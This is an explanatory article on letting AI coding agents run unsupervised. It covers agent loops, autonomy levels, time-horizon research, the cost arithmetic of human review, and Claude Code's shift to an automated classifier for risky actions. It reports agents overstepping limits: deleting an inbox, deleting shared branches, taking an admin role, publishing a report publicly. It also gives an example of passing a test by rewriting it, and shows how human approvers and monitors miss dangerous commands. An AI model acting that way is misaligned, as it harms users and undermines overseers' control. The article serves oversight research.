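# The "let AI cook" trend: arguments and evidence on AI agents that work with little supervision

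## What it means to let an AI agent work alone

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, receives the result, and then chooses the next action until it stops. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent may take hundreds of actions from one instruction, such as editing files, running commands, searching the web or sending an email. A person can approve these actions one at a time, but developers and companies increasingly give the agent a goal and leave it to work for hours or days. An unattended run is a period when an agent works without anyone reviewing or approving its individual actions.

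The slang for this is to "let it cook". To let someone cook is to let them work without interruption, usually at something they do well. According to Dictionary.com's entry on *let him cook*, people often attribute the phrase to the rapper Lil B, who has used it on social media since at least 2010, and sports fans later used it about athletes they thought coaches were holding back. By January 2023, when Know Your Meme's *What Does 'Let Him Cook' Mean?* (2023) appeared, the phrase was widespread on TikTok and Twitter, and many of its users did not know where it came from. People also say "who let him cook" to mock someone who is about to make a mess of things.

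Programmers have applied the phrase to agents since at least early 2026. The command-line tool *cook*, which installs from a package called "let-it-cook", takes a task such as "Implement dark mode" and has one agent do the work and a reviewer check it. A third step, the gate, then decides whether the work is done or needs another round, up to a default limit of three rounds. The tool was posted on the forum Hacker News on 7 March 2026, according to AI Productivity's *Cook Automates the Work-Review-Fix Loop for Claude, Codex, and OpenCode*. In May of that year, the user thecupisblue posted an essay called *Let the AI Cook* on the same forum. It is unclear who first used the phrase this way. Another developer commented on staticvar's Hacker News post *Cook* that they had posted an unrelated agent, also called cook, a few days earlier. *Prodigy*, an early prototype for automating work with the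 model Claude, also uses "cook" as its run command.

### How an agent works

A language model by itself only produces text, by predicting what comes next in a document. It cannot open a file or run a program. According to The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, turning a model into an agent takes only a small scratchpad and a few tools. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) calls the program around the model a harness. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude is the model and Claude Code is the harness.

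The harness sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model may then write a tool call, which is a request for a single action, such as running a command or changing a line in a file. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the earlier text and sends it all back to the model. This loop repeats until the model writes an ordinary reply with no tool call, which the user reads. Anthropic documents this cycle for Claude Code, and InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The text grows with every pass, and the model can take in only a limited amount, so the harness also has to manage what stays in.

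The stopping condition matters a good deal when nobody is watching the agent. Usually the model's own output ends the run. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* says that Claude stops when it judges that it has finished or needs more context, so an agent that wrongly judges it has finished will stop anyway and report success. A user can also cap the number of rounds or the spending, or set a condition that the harness tests after each turn. The best such condition is an automatic check, such as a test, score or proof checker, that judges the output without a person. The gate in the cook tool is weaker because another model decides when the work is good enough. AI Productivity's article on the tool objected that agents tend to approve their own patterns, so a loop of self-review may settle on work that the agent likes but that is wrong.

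### One task, and the places where a person can step in

PHP Architect's *Introduction to Loop Engineering* (2026) gives "Make these tests pass" as the classic job for an agent loop. Suppose a library's software charges 10 pence for each day a book is overdue. One test expects a fine of 40 pence for a book four days late, but the program returns 50 because it also counts the day of return.

1. The developer asks the agent to make the test pass and open a pull request, which is a proposed change to a code base that somebody reviews before it joins the main version. At this point the developer can narrow the job, put the test files off limits, or restrict the commands and folders that the agent may use.
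2. The model requests a run of the tests. If the harness is set to show permission prompts, it pauses here and asks a person to approve this one action. The developer can refuse.
3. The failure message comes back, and the model asks to read the file that computes fines. Someone who is following along can see whether the agent is looking in the right place, and can interrupt if it isn't.
4. The model requests an edit. Two different edits would make the test pass. One corrects the count of days. The other changes the expected fine in the test from 40 pence to 50, which leaves every borrower overcharged. A developer could catch the bad edit at a permission prompt, or by watching the screen.
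5. The harness runs the tests again. If they still fail, the reading, editing and testing repeat without anyone's help until they pass or the run hits a cap.
6. The agent opens the pull request with a description of what it did. The developer reads the change and then merges it, sends it back or closes it.

A person who approves each action has to click before the agent can take it. A person who watches and interrupts lets the agent go ahead, but has to notice trouble while there is still time to stop it. A developer who reviews only the result can be away for the whole run and look at the pull request afterwards. Anthropic advertises this choice in its definition of agentic coding, in which the user may "watch, redirect, or step away".

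In the library example, reviewing only the result is reasonable. The change sits in a draft, the old version still exists, and a careful reader of the pull request will notice that the agent has altered the test. Willison works in much the same way. Agents open most of the changes to his projects as pull requests, and he iterates on each one until it is complete before merging it. A person does have to read the change, though, because the automatic check would have passed either edit. PHP Architect similarly warns that passing tests show that the code does something, but a person still has to find out whether it does the right thing. If the task had been to clear out old customer records or answer the library's email, the agent's actions would have taken effect before anyone reviewed them.

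### Levels of autonomy

These choices belong to whoever sets up the agent, and the model's skill does not settle them. That is the main claim of Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to act without the user's involvement, and they sort agents into five levels by the role that is left to the user:

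| Level | The user's role | How the work goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and drives the work; the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent takes the lead and comes to the user for feedback and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent does the work and the user signs off on what it brings for approval |
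| 5 | Observer | The agent works and the user watches |

Feng and colleagues hold the model, the tools and the request fixed and change only the user's role, to show that the levels are a design choice. Their example is a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States. When the user is an operator, the agent suggests search queries when the user opens a browser, and summarises a document when asked. A collaborator might hand the reading to the agent and keep the data analysis. A consultant comments on the agent's plan and can pause the work, but may be unable to take it over.

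Feng and colleagues count an agent that must consult its user before each action as having low autonomy, however capable it is. A developer who approves a permission prompt for every command is therefore not a level 4 "approver", despite the name.

They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends partly on the tools available. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs unwatched in the background all day has little agency and a lot of autonomy. An agent that can use the web, the file system and a bank account but stops to ask before each step has a lot of agency and little autonomy. Anyone worried about an agent can therefore adjust what it can reach separately from how long it runs without a person. The five levels are less useful for describing how many agents someone runs. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) argues that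 most debates confuse how far a developer leaves one agent alone with how many agents the developer coordinates at once. For either, Osmani asks "what level does this task deserve, and what verification makes that level defensible?"

### From Auto-GPT to repeated loops

Auto-GPT, an open-source program from 2023, was an early attempt to have a language model pursue a goal by itself. *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, reproduces a version that told the model to respond only in JSON, a format that ordinary code can read, so that the program could extract the next command and execute it. Plugins added commands such as Google searches. The program attracted great attention and then stalled. Sequoia Capital wrote in *"Goldilocks" Agents and the Power of Custom Cognitive Architectures* that with hindsight Auto-GPT was "too general and unconstrained". That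 is one investor's opinion, but DeepLearning.AI's *Build an Autonomous Agent Using This Simple Recipe* describes a similar problem with bare loops in general. According to the article, a few lines of code are enough for an agent that is highly autonomous, moderately capable and highly unreliable, but hardly any commercially valuable agents work that way. They rely on scaffolding, code that guides the model from step to step.

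Programming suited agents better, since a computer can run the code and check whether it works. OpenAI launched the command-line version of Codex in April 2025, according to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026). In the middle of that year, the developer Geoffrey Huntley devised the "Ralph Wiggum method", a short script that gives an agent the same goal again and again. PHP Architect traces a line from that script to the spring of 2026, when OpenAI added Goals to Codex and Anthropic gave Claude Code /goal, a command that keeps the agent working until a condition set by the user is met. In January 2026, *Self-Improving Coding Agents* (Osmani, 2026) described the appeal of going home and waking up to new features, already tested and ready for review. But every pass costs money, and an agent that runs for hours accumulates stale context and drifts from its goal, so PHP Architect recommends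 short loops with a clear end. Anthropic reported that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. The need for scaffolding may also be shrinking. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School once expected that people would have to design agents' workflows carefully, but now finds that newer models plan their own steps well enough for this to matter less, according to Adevărul's *Agenții de inteligență artificială nu mai așteaptă instrucțiuni*.

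### How long agents can work, and how long people let them

The usual measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, most often 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. METR estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It estimated that model's horizon at 16 hours or more, and cautioned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

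A model fails half of the tasks whose length matches its 50% time horizon, so the horizon doesn't show how long one can safely leave an agent alone. It measures how long tasks take humans, and a model may finish a five-hour task much faster. METR also runs its tests in an idealised setting, where no human intervenes and errors harm nobody.

The best data on how long people actually leave agents to work come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which analysed millions of interactions from two sources. The Claude Code data cover whole sessions, but they come from a single product that people use overwhelmingly for software. The data from Anthropic's public API, through which other companies build on Claude, cover a much wider range of uses, but only as isolated tool calls, 998,481 of them in the main sample. To protect privacy, no one read the transcripts,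 and Claude itself classified complexity, risk and human involvement.

Anthropic measured the length of Claude Code's turns, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, has a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Only the longest turns grew, with the 99.9th percentile (the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds) rising from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

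The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that capability alone did not drive the rise, and that people were also learning to trust the tool and trying more ambitious work. It also describes a "deployment overhang", in which models could handle more autonomy than users give them. That may be right, but Anthropic admits that turn length is a rough measure, because a faster model shortens turns and a harder task lengthens them. The longest turns also got somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled and people came back from their holidays to more tightly defined work. The figures cover interactive sessions, so agents that a script starts overnight may well be missing.

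As users gained experience, they approved fewer actions individually but interrupted the agent more often. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approval, with no permission prompts. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while experienced users interrupted around 9%.

Experienced users can trust an agent more and still interrupt it more often, because they correct its mistakes later than new users do. Suppose the agent is about to change the library's test when it should be fixing the fine. A new user gets a permission prompt for that edit and refuses it, so there is nothing left to interrupt. An experienced user has switched the prompts off, so they stop the run when they see the edit. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving actions to monitoring them.

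I would put it a little more weakly than that, were the data mine to interpret.

The data fit other explanations too. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction regardless of supervision. Claude Code also required approval for each action by default at the time, so auto-approval may have risen partly because people changed a setting they never liked. (Anthropic has since switched the default to auto mode, in which a second model vets risky actions.) At an interruption rate of 9%, about 91% of turns ran without interruption, and the data don't show whether anyone was watching them. A more useful measure would be the catch rate, the share of bad actions that a reviewer stops, but Anthropic did not measure it.

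Users interrupted Claude most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Claude also stopped on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches, and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic counts these pauses as a kind of oversight but cautions that they may not come at the right moments.

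On the public API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The 73% is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Humans appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler, partly because approving every step becomes tedious when there are thousands. Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where a person who doesn't review each step can still check the finished code by running it. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's output may take considerable effort in law, medicine or finance, and expects this could slow the growth of trust in those fields.

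## The arguments for and against, and the arithmetic of checking

Both sides of the argument over unattended runs accept that agents make mistakes. They disagree about whether a person who approves each step would catch those mistakes, and whether catching them would be worth the person's time. Part of that disagreement is a matter of arithmetic, and the rest depends on facts about agents and reviewers that could be measured.

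### The case for leaving the agent alone

An agent that waits for approval works only as fast as the person approving. The blogger adlrocha, in *Stop Micromanaging your agents*, calls every approval gate a bottleneck and suggests treating the agent as a contractor. The person writes down the task and its limits, and the agent gets in touch only when it reaches one. adlrocha reports a marked gain in throughput, but still reviews the output of about 90% of the agents they build, partly because writing a good brief takes effort that they keep putting off. The argument would fail if preparation and repair took as much time as skipping approvals saved. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that somebody still has to decide beforehand what the agent may do, and afterwards validate the result and repair any unintended effects. Yoav Shoham, a co-founder of AI21 Labs, says in *AI agents that do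 your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) that for most business processes the work of making agents reliable often outweighs the benefit.

Approvals may also catch very little. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five actions a day to its human reviewer with one that refers five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second system's reviewer is tired and used to clicking "Approve", so a malicious action late in the day goes through. The second system looks safer only if we assume that every request gets the same scrutiny. A company could test this by adding known bad actions to a reviewer's queue and counting how many the reviewer stops. If the reviewer still stopped most of them at the end of a long day, the argument would fail. Even if the argument holds, it supports using fewer, better-placed approval prompts at least as well as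 it supports using none.

Ethan Mollick thinks newer models plan their own steps well. This leads to the argument that a capable model does better with a goal than with step-by-step direction, because it discovers things during the run that nobody knew when they wrote the instructions, such as which file contains the bug. A fair test would give one model the same tasks both ways. Until someone runs that test, the most relevant result comes from SWE-CoWork, a benchmark that placed 11 leading models in a simulated software company. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each of the 101 assignments came with 26 simulated colleagues, who held scattered and sometimes conflicting requirements. The two best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the tests for whether a change fixes the bug, but fully completed fewer than 8%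 of the assignments. Step-by-step direction might have done no better, but the result suggests that a goal is enough only if the agent can find out what the people who set it want.

The next argument is that failed runs are easy to discard. Shoham's example is an agent that reads 10,000 websites overnight and brings back a few interesting items. If the items are dull, little is lost. adlrocha describes a research loop by Andrej Karpathy in which an agent edits a training program about 100 times a night, keeping each edit if the score improves and reverting it if not. This works because the check is quick and automatic, and the edits affect nothing outside the experiment.

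Discarding runs wastes more work on longer tasks, though, as *The Half-Life Tax* points out. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on a one-hour task, and its chance of success halves with each further hour. It would need an average of two runs, or two hours of work, to succeed once on a one-hour task, and eight runs, or 24 hours, on a three-hour task. Retrying also helps less if the same tasks keep failing. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

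The last argument for giving agents more freedom is that rivals may do it anyway. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of Box, told Goldman that handing work to a coding agent through Slack, a workplace chat program, seemed crazy two years earlier and is now standard for modern engineering teams. Levie was describing a change in habits, but the argument also assumes that a company that still approves every step hurts only itself, while its customers get agent-built software from somebody else. This is true only if delegation gives a real advantage, so the argument would be much weaker if closely supervised teams kept pace with the others. Even a real advantage wouldn't help anyone decide which actions can safely go unchecked.

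### The case against

An agent can do damage without making an error in the ordinary sense if it overreaches, meaning that it pursues the user's goal in ways the user didn't authorize. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces this risk to the main attraction of agents, which is that they need few instructions and choose their own way of working, because that freedom also lets them delete files, make payments or publish private data without permission. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told an agent to ask before acting, and it deleted her inbox anyway. This argument would be weaker if, in long runs where an unauthorized shortcut was available, agents almost never took it. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes that the surrounding software enforce a fixed set of permitted behaviour instead of relying on the agent's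 restraint.

Agents also produce work faster than people can review it. Mitchell and colleagues describe overseers who fall back on shortcuts when faced with a stream of plans, tool calls and results. In one study they cite, experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Summaries are quicker to read, but *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that a summary can hide the moment when the agent took the decisive action, and that the system that did the work may also write the evidence that it went well. A team that quadrupled its output while its reviewers' hours and defect rate stayed level would be a good counterexample.

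The next objection is that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described the "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice and awareness its operator has when something goes wrong. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Much of their evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, so it is unclear how large the effect is on people who supervise agents. Researchers could measure it by planting faults and comparing how well they are caught by long-time supervisors and by equally skilled people who still do the work themselves. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often than new ones, which is weak evidence against the idea that vigilance fades, although nobody knows whether they interrupt at the right moments. The objection also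 doesn't support having people click "Approve" all day. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important points, rotation of reviewers and regular practice of the underlying skill.

It may also be unclear who is responsible for the damage. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports a legal scholar's worry that the overseer becomes a "liability sponge", who absorbs the blame for failures they could not realistically prevent. adlrocha shows how naturally this happens by remarking that a person who pushes an agent's code without looking at it is to blame, though that person may have had 500 requests to review that day. The objection would weaken if courts and employers regularly held responsible whoever could have prevented the harm, including the company that set the number of requests.

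### How errors add up

The remaining objection is usually that errors accumulate over many steps. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, says a system that is 95% accurate on each step "becomes chaotic" over 20 steps. If a single error ruins the result, such a system succeeds only about 36% of the time.

If a better agent takes 100 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of an error, the chance of an error-free run is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A reviewer who catches and fixes 90% of errors lowers the error rate to 0.1% per step, which raises the chance to about 90%. A reviewer who catches 14% raises it only to about 42%.

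*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula. If each step succeeds with probability p, a run of t steps succeeds with probability p^t, so an agent has a success rate of s on tasks of about ln(s) / ln(p) steps. An agent that is 90% accurate per step therefore succeeds half the time on tasks of about 7 steps. At 99% accuracy, the length rises to about 69 steps, and at 99.9% to about 693.

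Sinha and colleagues find this encouraging, since a small gain in accuracy per step makes a much longer task possible. The software trainer Jason Gorman agrees on the arithmetic but is more pessimistic about how hard the next gain will be. In *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, Gorman (2026) points out that going from 90% to 99% reliability is a tenfold improvement, and says it is as hard as getting to 90% was, with the step to 99.9% just as hard again.

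The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects itself, but agents do correct themselves. In the library example, the agent goes back to the code when a test fails. If an agent repairs half of its errors before they matter, the chance of an error-free result in the 100-step illustration rises from 37% to 61% without any reviewer.

Errors can also cluster. Suppose that in one run out of five, the agent misreads the task at the start and goes wrong on 5% of its steps, while the other four runs contain no errors. The average error rate is still 1%, but about 80% of runs are error-free. A reviewer would do better to read the agent's plan once, looking for the misreading, than to approve 100 separate steps.

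Some errors cause others. Suppose the error rate in a 100-step run is 1% per step until the first error and 5% from then on. The chance of a clean run is still 37%, because the rate doesn't change until the first error. But the average number of errors per run rises from 1 to about 2.5. In this case, catching an error early also prevents later ones.

Sinha and colleagues found this last pattern in a deliberately simple experiment. They gave models a list of words, each with a number. On every turn, a model had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a correct run fell below 50% within 15 turns. The researchers then planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. The more they planted, the worse the models did on turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but models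 that reason at length before answering did not. One such model, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

Those were 2025 models, and the step counts are out of date. The task also differed from most agent work because the models got no feedback on whether their total was right. A coding agent that sees its tests fail has a better chance of recovering from a mistake.

### Does a long run get riskier as it goes on?

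Real tasks rarely divide into neat steps, so Toby Ord of the University of Oxford used time instead. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), he proposed that an agent that hasn't yet failed has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time as METR does. This chance is called the hazard. If it is constant, METR's 50% time horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

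Ord suggested that this happens because long tasks contain many subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole. The model also predicts how short a task must be for an agent to be reliable. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh, and the 99% horizon a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about a quarter, which is reasonably close to the predicted third. By this rule, an agent with a ten-hour 50% horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about nine minutes. Ord cautioned that the evidence was only suggestive and came from one suite of tasks that software could score automatically.

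He changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted another researcher's reanalysis of METR's data, which used a curve with one more parameter, k. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

2^(−(t/T)^k).

When k is 1, the hazard is constant. When k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the early part becomes less likely to fail. Estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI models, and the estimate for humans was about 0.37.

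A falling hazard makes an agent more likely to succeed on very long tasks. With k at 0.6, an agent with a ten-hour horizon succeeds on 35% of twenty-hour tasks, compared with 25% under a constant hazard. But because more of the failures come early, the agent is less reliable on short tasks, and its 99% horizon shrinks from nine minutes to about half a minute. METR's curve fits the data about as well, yet Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer than the new curve. He concludes that horizons at this level of reliability, which much useful work requires, are "deeply uncertain".

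The data may not even show that the hazard falls. Zhao argues that the curve mixes what happens within a task with the differences between tasks. Suppose that half of all tasks are hard, with a 50% chance of failure in each hour, and half are easy, with a 10% chance. Neither kind gets safer as it goes on. The agent completes 70% of one-hour tasks on average, so a constant hazard would predict 24% for four-hour tasks. The actual figure would be 36%, because nearly all of the successes come from the easy kind. An analyst who saw only the averages would wrongly infer that the hazard fell during each task. (Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.)

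Zhao therefore looked at repeated runs of the same task, which help to separate the two explanations. Under certain assumptions, the chance that two runs both succeed shows whether the hazard rises or falls. No model's results clearly showed a falling hazard. In the older of METR's two data releases, the results for the five strongest models pointed to a rising hazard. In the newer release, the results for nine of ten leading models did too, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

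Zhao wrote the paper alone, with AI assistants doing much of the mathematics and coding, which Zhao says were personally checked. The paper also relies on assumptions that the data cannot verify. Even a rising hazard might only mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for humans. Supervisors therefore have no good grounds to relax merely because a run has gone well for several hours.

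### When a check pays

How often an agent fails is only part of what a supervisor needs to know. A check is worth making if it prevents more loss on average than it costs. Let q be the chance that an action is bad, c the reviewer's catch rate, L the loss if a bad action goes ahead, and a the cost of one check. Without a check, the expected loss is q × L. With a check, the expected cost is a + q × (1 − c) × L, because the reviewer costs money every time and still misses some bad actions. The check pays when

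q × c × L > a.

Suppose that one action in a thousand is bad and that checking an action takes 20 seconds, which costs $0.30 if the checker is paid $54 an hour.

| Loss from a bad action | Catch rate | Expected saving per check | Saving minus the $0.30 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 90% | $0.045 | −$0.255 |
| $50 | 14% | $0.007 | −$0.293 |
| $100,000 | 90% | $90 | $89.70 |
| $100,000 | 14% | $14 | $13.70 |

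The 90% reviewer breaks even when the possible loss is about $333, and the 14% reviewer at about $2,143. Both are therefore worth paying for on the $100,000 action, and neither is on the $50 action.

Mistakes tend to be more expensive when an action is irreversible. If an agent deletes a company's database, the loss is roughly the cost of restoring it from a backup, but without a backup the company may lose its business. The check also has to come before the action, because an agent that asks afterward is merely notifying the person, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that rolling back such an action may be impossible, but also that oversight can cost enough to defeat the purpose of using an agent.

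The cost of approvals is easy to underestimate because each one is quick. Two hundred approvals at 20 seconds each take 67 minutes and cost $60. If each of the 200 actions puts $50 at risk, a reviewer who catches 90% of the bad ones saves $9. In Anthropic's API data, 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible. At that rate, a person who approved only irreversible calls would see one or two prompts per 200 calls and spend about half a minute on them.

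A person or program first has to recognise which actions are dangerous, and people often disagree. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity*, their agreement scored 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. A company that wants few prompts must accept that some dangerous actions look routine.

Routine prompts cost more if they tire the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer would catch 90% of bad actions if asked only about the $100,000 action, but 14% after 199 routine requests. The expected saving on the important action would drop from $90 to $14, so the routine requests would cost $76 in lost protection, on top of almost $60 in time.

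A reviewer can also stop good actions by mistake. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tests AI supervisors partly on this. The supervisor must decide whether to let an agent proceed before each irreversible action in a simulated back office, and it may intervene only once per run. It loses marks for allowing a mistake or for breaking a run that would have succeeded. False alarms matter most when bad actions are rare. If a reviewer wrongly stops 1% of good actions and each stop costs $5 in delay, false alarms add about $0.05 to every check, which is more than the 90% reviewer saves on the $50 action.

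Companies can make checks cheaper as well as less frequent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes that an agent waiting for approval should continue with any steps that don't depend on the answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* considers it impossible for people to approve every action as agents' tasks get longer. It recommends human decisions at set points, matched to the risk and reversibility of the action, with fewer approvals for agents that have proved reliable. The rule supports fewer approvals for routine work, but much less so for the most dangerous actions. If an agent became ten times more reliable, so that one action in 10,000 was bad, a $0.30 check by a reviewer who catches 14% of bad actions would still save an average of $1.40 when a bad action would lose $100,000.

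The rule counts only average losses, so a small firm that a $100,000 loss would bankrupt has reason to check more than the rule suggests. The person who decides whether to check may also not bear the loss. An employee who lets an agent email customers unchecked saves time, but the customers bear much of the harm from a bad message. *When Agents Act Unwatched* therefore recommends concentrating human attention on actions that are hard to reverse or that affect people other than the one who delegated the work.

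## Claude Code stops asking permission for each action

In August 2026, Anthropic stopped having Claude Code ask most users to approve each risky action. A second model now makes most of those decisions. A study Anthropic published at the time found that people caught about 14% of bad actions on average, which is the rate used earlier in the arithmetic of checking. Anthropic has strong evidence that people approve dangerous commands, but weaker evidence that the new arrangement makes real work safer, mainly because of which groups of people it compared.

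### From manual approval to auto mode

By default, Claude Code used to need the user's permission to edit a file, run a command or read files outside the folder where it started, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), an outside survey of agents in use. Users who disliked the prompts could turn on bypass mode, which removes the prompts without replacing them.

Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for the Team plan, and every Claude Code user could choose it by 10 July, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. People who had deliberately chosen another setting kept it. On 22 October, Anthropic updated *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) to say that auto mode would also become the default in most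 of its Claude apps on the same plans, starting the following week.

Large companies at first had to opt in to auto mode, but as of November 2026, Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the editor VS Code. This applies to every plan and cloud provider from version 2.1.283. Administrators can switch auto mode off. Organisations on the configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start with manual approval, as do unattended runs started by a script. In those runs, Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless somebody has arranged approval in advance. On 4 November, Anthropic also made a similar policy, labelled "Judge risky actions", the default in its guided setup for new managed agents.

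The second model is a classifier meant to block actions that are irreversible or destructive, or that reach outside the user's own environment, and to let the rest run. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. If actions keep getting blocked, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

Anthropic mostly wants to stop agents from overreaching. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's internal log in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code base. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In later examples from Anthropic's internal use of auto mode, the classifier stopped two agents. One had to set up read-only access to billing and tried to use a role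 with full administrative control. The other tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed.

Besides removing permission prompts, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions depend on them, according to Anthropic. In its February study of autonomy, Anthropic had counted such pauses as a form of oversight.

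### What people did with the prompts

Anthropic reported in August that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, compared with the 93% it reported in March. The company attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of that by itself. If one request in a thousand were dangerous and there were no other reason to refuse, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests. Anthropic concedes that most permission prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

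Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence of fatigue. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost anything. Although manual approval was the official default, about 62% of users had either used bypass mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about commands.

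The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval before starting work, compared with 3% of individual actions.

At the library whose software tracks overdue books, the librarian might ask an agent to clear out old customer records. If the agent's plan proposed deleting every account unused for two years, the librarian would object, knowing that some borrowers come back after three. A permission prompt for the same work, perhaps the fortieth of the afternoon, would show the mistake only as a date in a database command, which the librarian couldn't judge.

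That suggests human review works better when it covers a whole piece of intended work rather than each step, and when it happens rarely and at a natural pause. But the gap overstates how much more carefully users review plans, because turning down a plan is also how they ask for changes. Anthropic labels the option "No, keep planning". Users presumably turned down many of the 39% because of taste or second thoughts about the task, not because they saw danger. People who ask for a plan may also be more careful to begin with, or have harder tasks.

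A good plan also doesn't rule out a bad action later. The agent in the billing case had an acceptable goal but went wrong in choosing how to reach it. Reading the plan catches a misunderstood task, but it does much less to prevent a bad shortcut that the agent finds two hours into the run. Preventing that requires checking actions as they happen.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

To find out how well people do that, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in an environment built for the study, knowing they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so an approval did no harm.

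The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
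| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode combined with an ordinary approval prompt, so that a command had to get past both the classifier and the tester, would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. The testers did even worse on the commands that auto mode missed, refusing 6 of 116, than on the ones it caught, refusing 137 of 937. Commands that were hard for the classifier to recognise may have been hard for people for the same reasons.

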